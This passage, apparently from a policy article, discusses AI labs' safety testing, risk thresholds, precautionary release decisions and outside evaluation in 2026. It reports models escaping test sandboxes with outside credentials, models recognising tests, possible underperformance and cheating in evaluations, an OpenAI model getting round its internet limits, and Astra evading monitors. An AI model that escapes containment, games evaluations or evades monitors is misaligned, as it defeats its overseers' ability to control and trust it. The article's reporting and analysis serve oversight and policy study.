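In November, Anthropic released its next major model as two products. Fable 5.2 is widely available and blocks high-risk cyber tasks and most biology research. Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions, and organisations have to apply for access. Anthropic spent longer on testing than before, although its product manager Dianne Penn said that "Pacing is not like pausing", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

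The extra testing gave no clear answer about behaviour. Anthropic ran the models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and they could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping that environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

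If, for example, Mythos 5.2 recognised the test in 80% of scenarios and never tried to escape in those, all of its escapes would come from the other 20%, where its rate would be 15.5% (3.1 / 0.2). That would still be below 39%, but five times the published 3.1%. Anthropic also used monitoring during training, records of internal use and outside tests, and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

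### What the written rules require

The developers' rules are more precise about which capabilities matter than about how sure the company must be. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's management can accept or reject the recommendation.

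The framework is clearer about underperformance. If a model might be holding back in tests, OpenAI must either find a test method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities. That is the right principle, but the bound can be hard to find. METR could not establish a reliable upper bound for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating alone, and deliberate failure could leave even less evidence.

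OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework and that it also needed an approach that went beyond it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases that require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI expects the safety cases to slow releases. The report also says that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in September, after one of them found a way round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

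Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied this rule to Opus 4. The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

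The new policy relies more on published risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive bad aims that the company has missed. It lists ways this could be wrong, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Such an argument can take account of more evidence than a pass mark can, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when it has failed. Anthropic also changed two thresholds that month, for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, so anyone comparing its later ratings with earlier ones has to check that the threshold is the same.

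Uncertainty can also undermine a pause that depends on competitors. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When players did not know exactly where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it and understood the stakes. Each player expected the others to hold back and so contributed less. AI companies are in a similar position if each will pause only when it is confident about what its rivals will do.

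The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most explicit rules about forecasts. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define risk tiers and must leave a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that users may bypass. These are the main reasons a test score can be too low. The code doesn't fix the size of the margin, which is sensible because the right size varies between models.

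The code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. They must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate, but they can give it as a range of dates or a probability distribution, which lets a company be honest about a weak forecast. In the earlier time-horizon example, a company could report a range from February 2027 to July 2028, and a regulator could then ask whether its safeguards would be ready by February 2027.

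These rules apply less clearly to models that a company has not released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the European and Californian rules, covers its released models. It also covers internal models in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades human oversight. Yet several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were being tested.

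### When precaution settles the decision

The decision-threshold test explains why precautionary classification worked better for ChatGPT Agent than it could for a model without adequate safeguards. The table gives the probability of danger above which each precaution is better than releasing the model without safeguards. It uses the earlier invented figures, in which releasing a dangerous model that way causes $1,000 million of harm.

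| Precaution | Cost, in millions of dollars | Share of harm prevented | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards with few false alarms | 9 | All | 0.9% |
| Safeguards with more false alarms | 20 | All | 2% |
| Safeguards that only half work | 20 | Half | 4% |
| Withholding the model while an older one stays on sale | 30 | All | 3% |
| Withholding the only model | 100 | All | 10% |

Suppose the evidence can only place the probability between 1% and 5%. That is enough to justify the least burdensome safeguards, which may include a filter. It is too low to justify withholding the only model, because being unable to rule out a risk is by itself a poor reason to give up a whole product. The range does not settle whether the three middle options are justified.

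Better safeguards can therefore make a vague forecast sufficient. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the protection is as robust as before. If the cost of safeguards fell in proportion to the blocks, from 20 to 9, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.9%. The developer could then justify the safeguards on weaker evidence without having learned anything new about the model.

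Selling the same model in two versions also reduces what users lose to restrictions, because people who need the risky capabilities can still apply for them. These users can gain a lot. Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer saying that Mythos 5.2 found flaws in Firefox at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor. But the developer has to judge customers as well as models.

The table also helps explain why OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost only what the newer model would have added. A company with no earlier model to sell would need stronger evidence, or greater concern about the harm, to make the same choice.

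The last two rows are too favourable to withholding because they assume a model does no harm if nobody outside the developer can use it. In November, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relayed an Axios report in which staff at the two companies doubted that some unreleased models could be released safely. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this. If withholding the only model prevented half of the harm, the threshold would rise from 10% to 20%. The developer might then do better to restrict its own use of the model or stop training it.

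In practice, developers have asked for more evidence of danger before taking more burdensome precautions. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out a capability. For Opus 5.5, it declined to apply the CB-2 label because it had specific evidence of weaknesses. OpenAI acted on a mere possibility in August, but paused only some of its work. This pattern is consistent with the formula, but also with companies wanting to keep selling models, and outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without seeing the evidence.

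### Who can check the judgement

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders see too little of that evidence. She considers companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. If a company reports that a risk is "low", an auditor can check that staff followed the procedure but may have no way to show that the conclusion is wrong.

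Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors, which seldom share such details privately, could then copy methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could reach their own conclusions. Readers could also tell whether an evaluator did a good job or was too friendly to the company that gave it access. She concedes that some material has to stay secret, and that METR's own report on Hugging Face left out its prompts and code.

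Her proposal needs more exceptions for biology and cyberattacks than for loss of control. A full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. A developer could still publish how many attempts it made, how far the model got and which result would have changed its decision. For Opus 5.5, it could describe in general terms the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 and how it tested for them.

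Leading companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, but access alone does not solve the problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results are useful. An evaluator with access can still lack the time, the right version of the model or permission to publish. The UK institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. If it had found nothing, that would have been very weak evidence about the finished model.

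Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a common problem. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice, so a company and an evaluator can both cite it and still disagree about whether three days of access is enough.

Evaluators may also test models under the wrong conditions. According to Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, published tests may not represent how companies use their models internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). After the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged having run models with their cyber safeguards off. A test of the public version, with its filters on, provides little evidence about that use.

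Several critics want someone other than the developer to make the final judgement. Newman and colleagues argue that government, universities and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 but told reporters that independent, government-approved regulators should verify safety. The United States government has already intervened at least once, in June 2026, when it restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters that block more cyber tasks. Hindustan Times reports that it later restored access to Mythos 5 for a smaller group of users.

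The developers accept part of the criticism. With Astra, OpenAI promised to share what it learns and be clear about what remains uncertain, and it did so when it disclosed that Astra can evade its monitors. In reply to the Axios report, a spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases, while Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the protection of its model weights and raise its alignment standards. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Anthropic had no model to test yet, so it based the decision entirely on what it expected the model to become. Amodei said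 the company might extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders will be able to judge that choice only if Anthropic publishes what progress it required and evidence that it made that progress.
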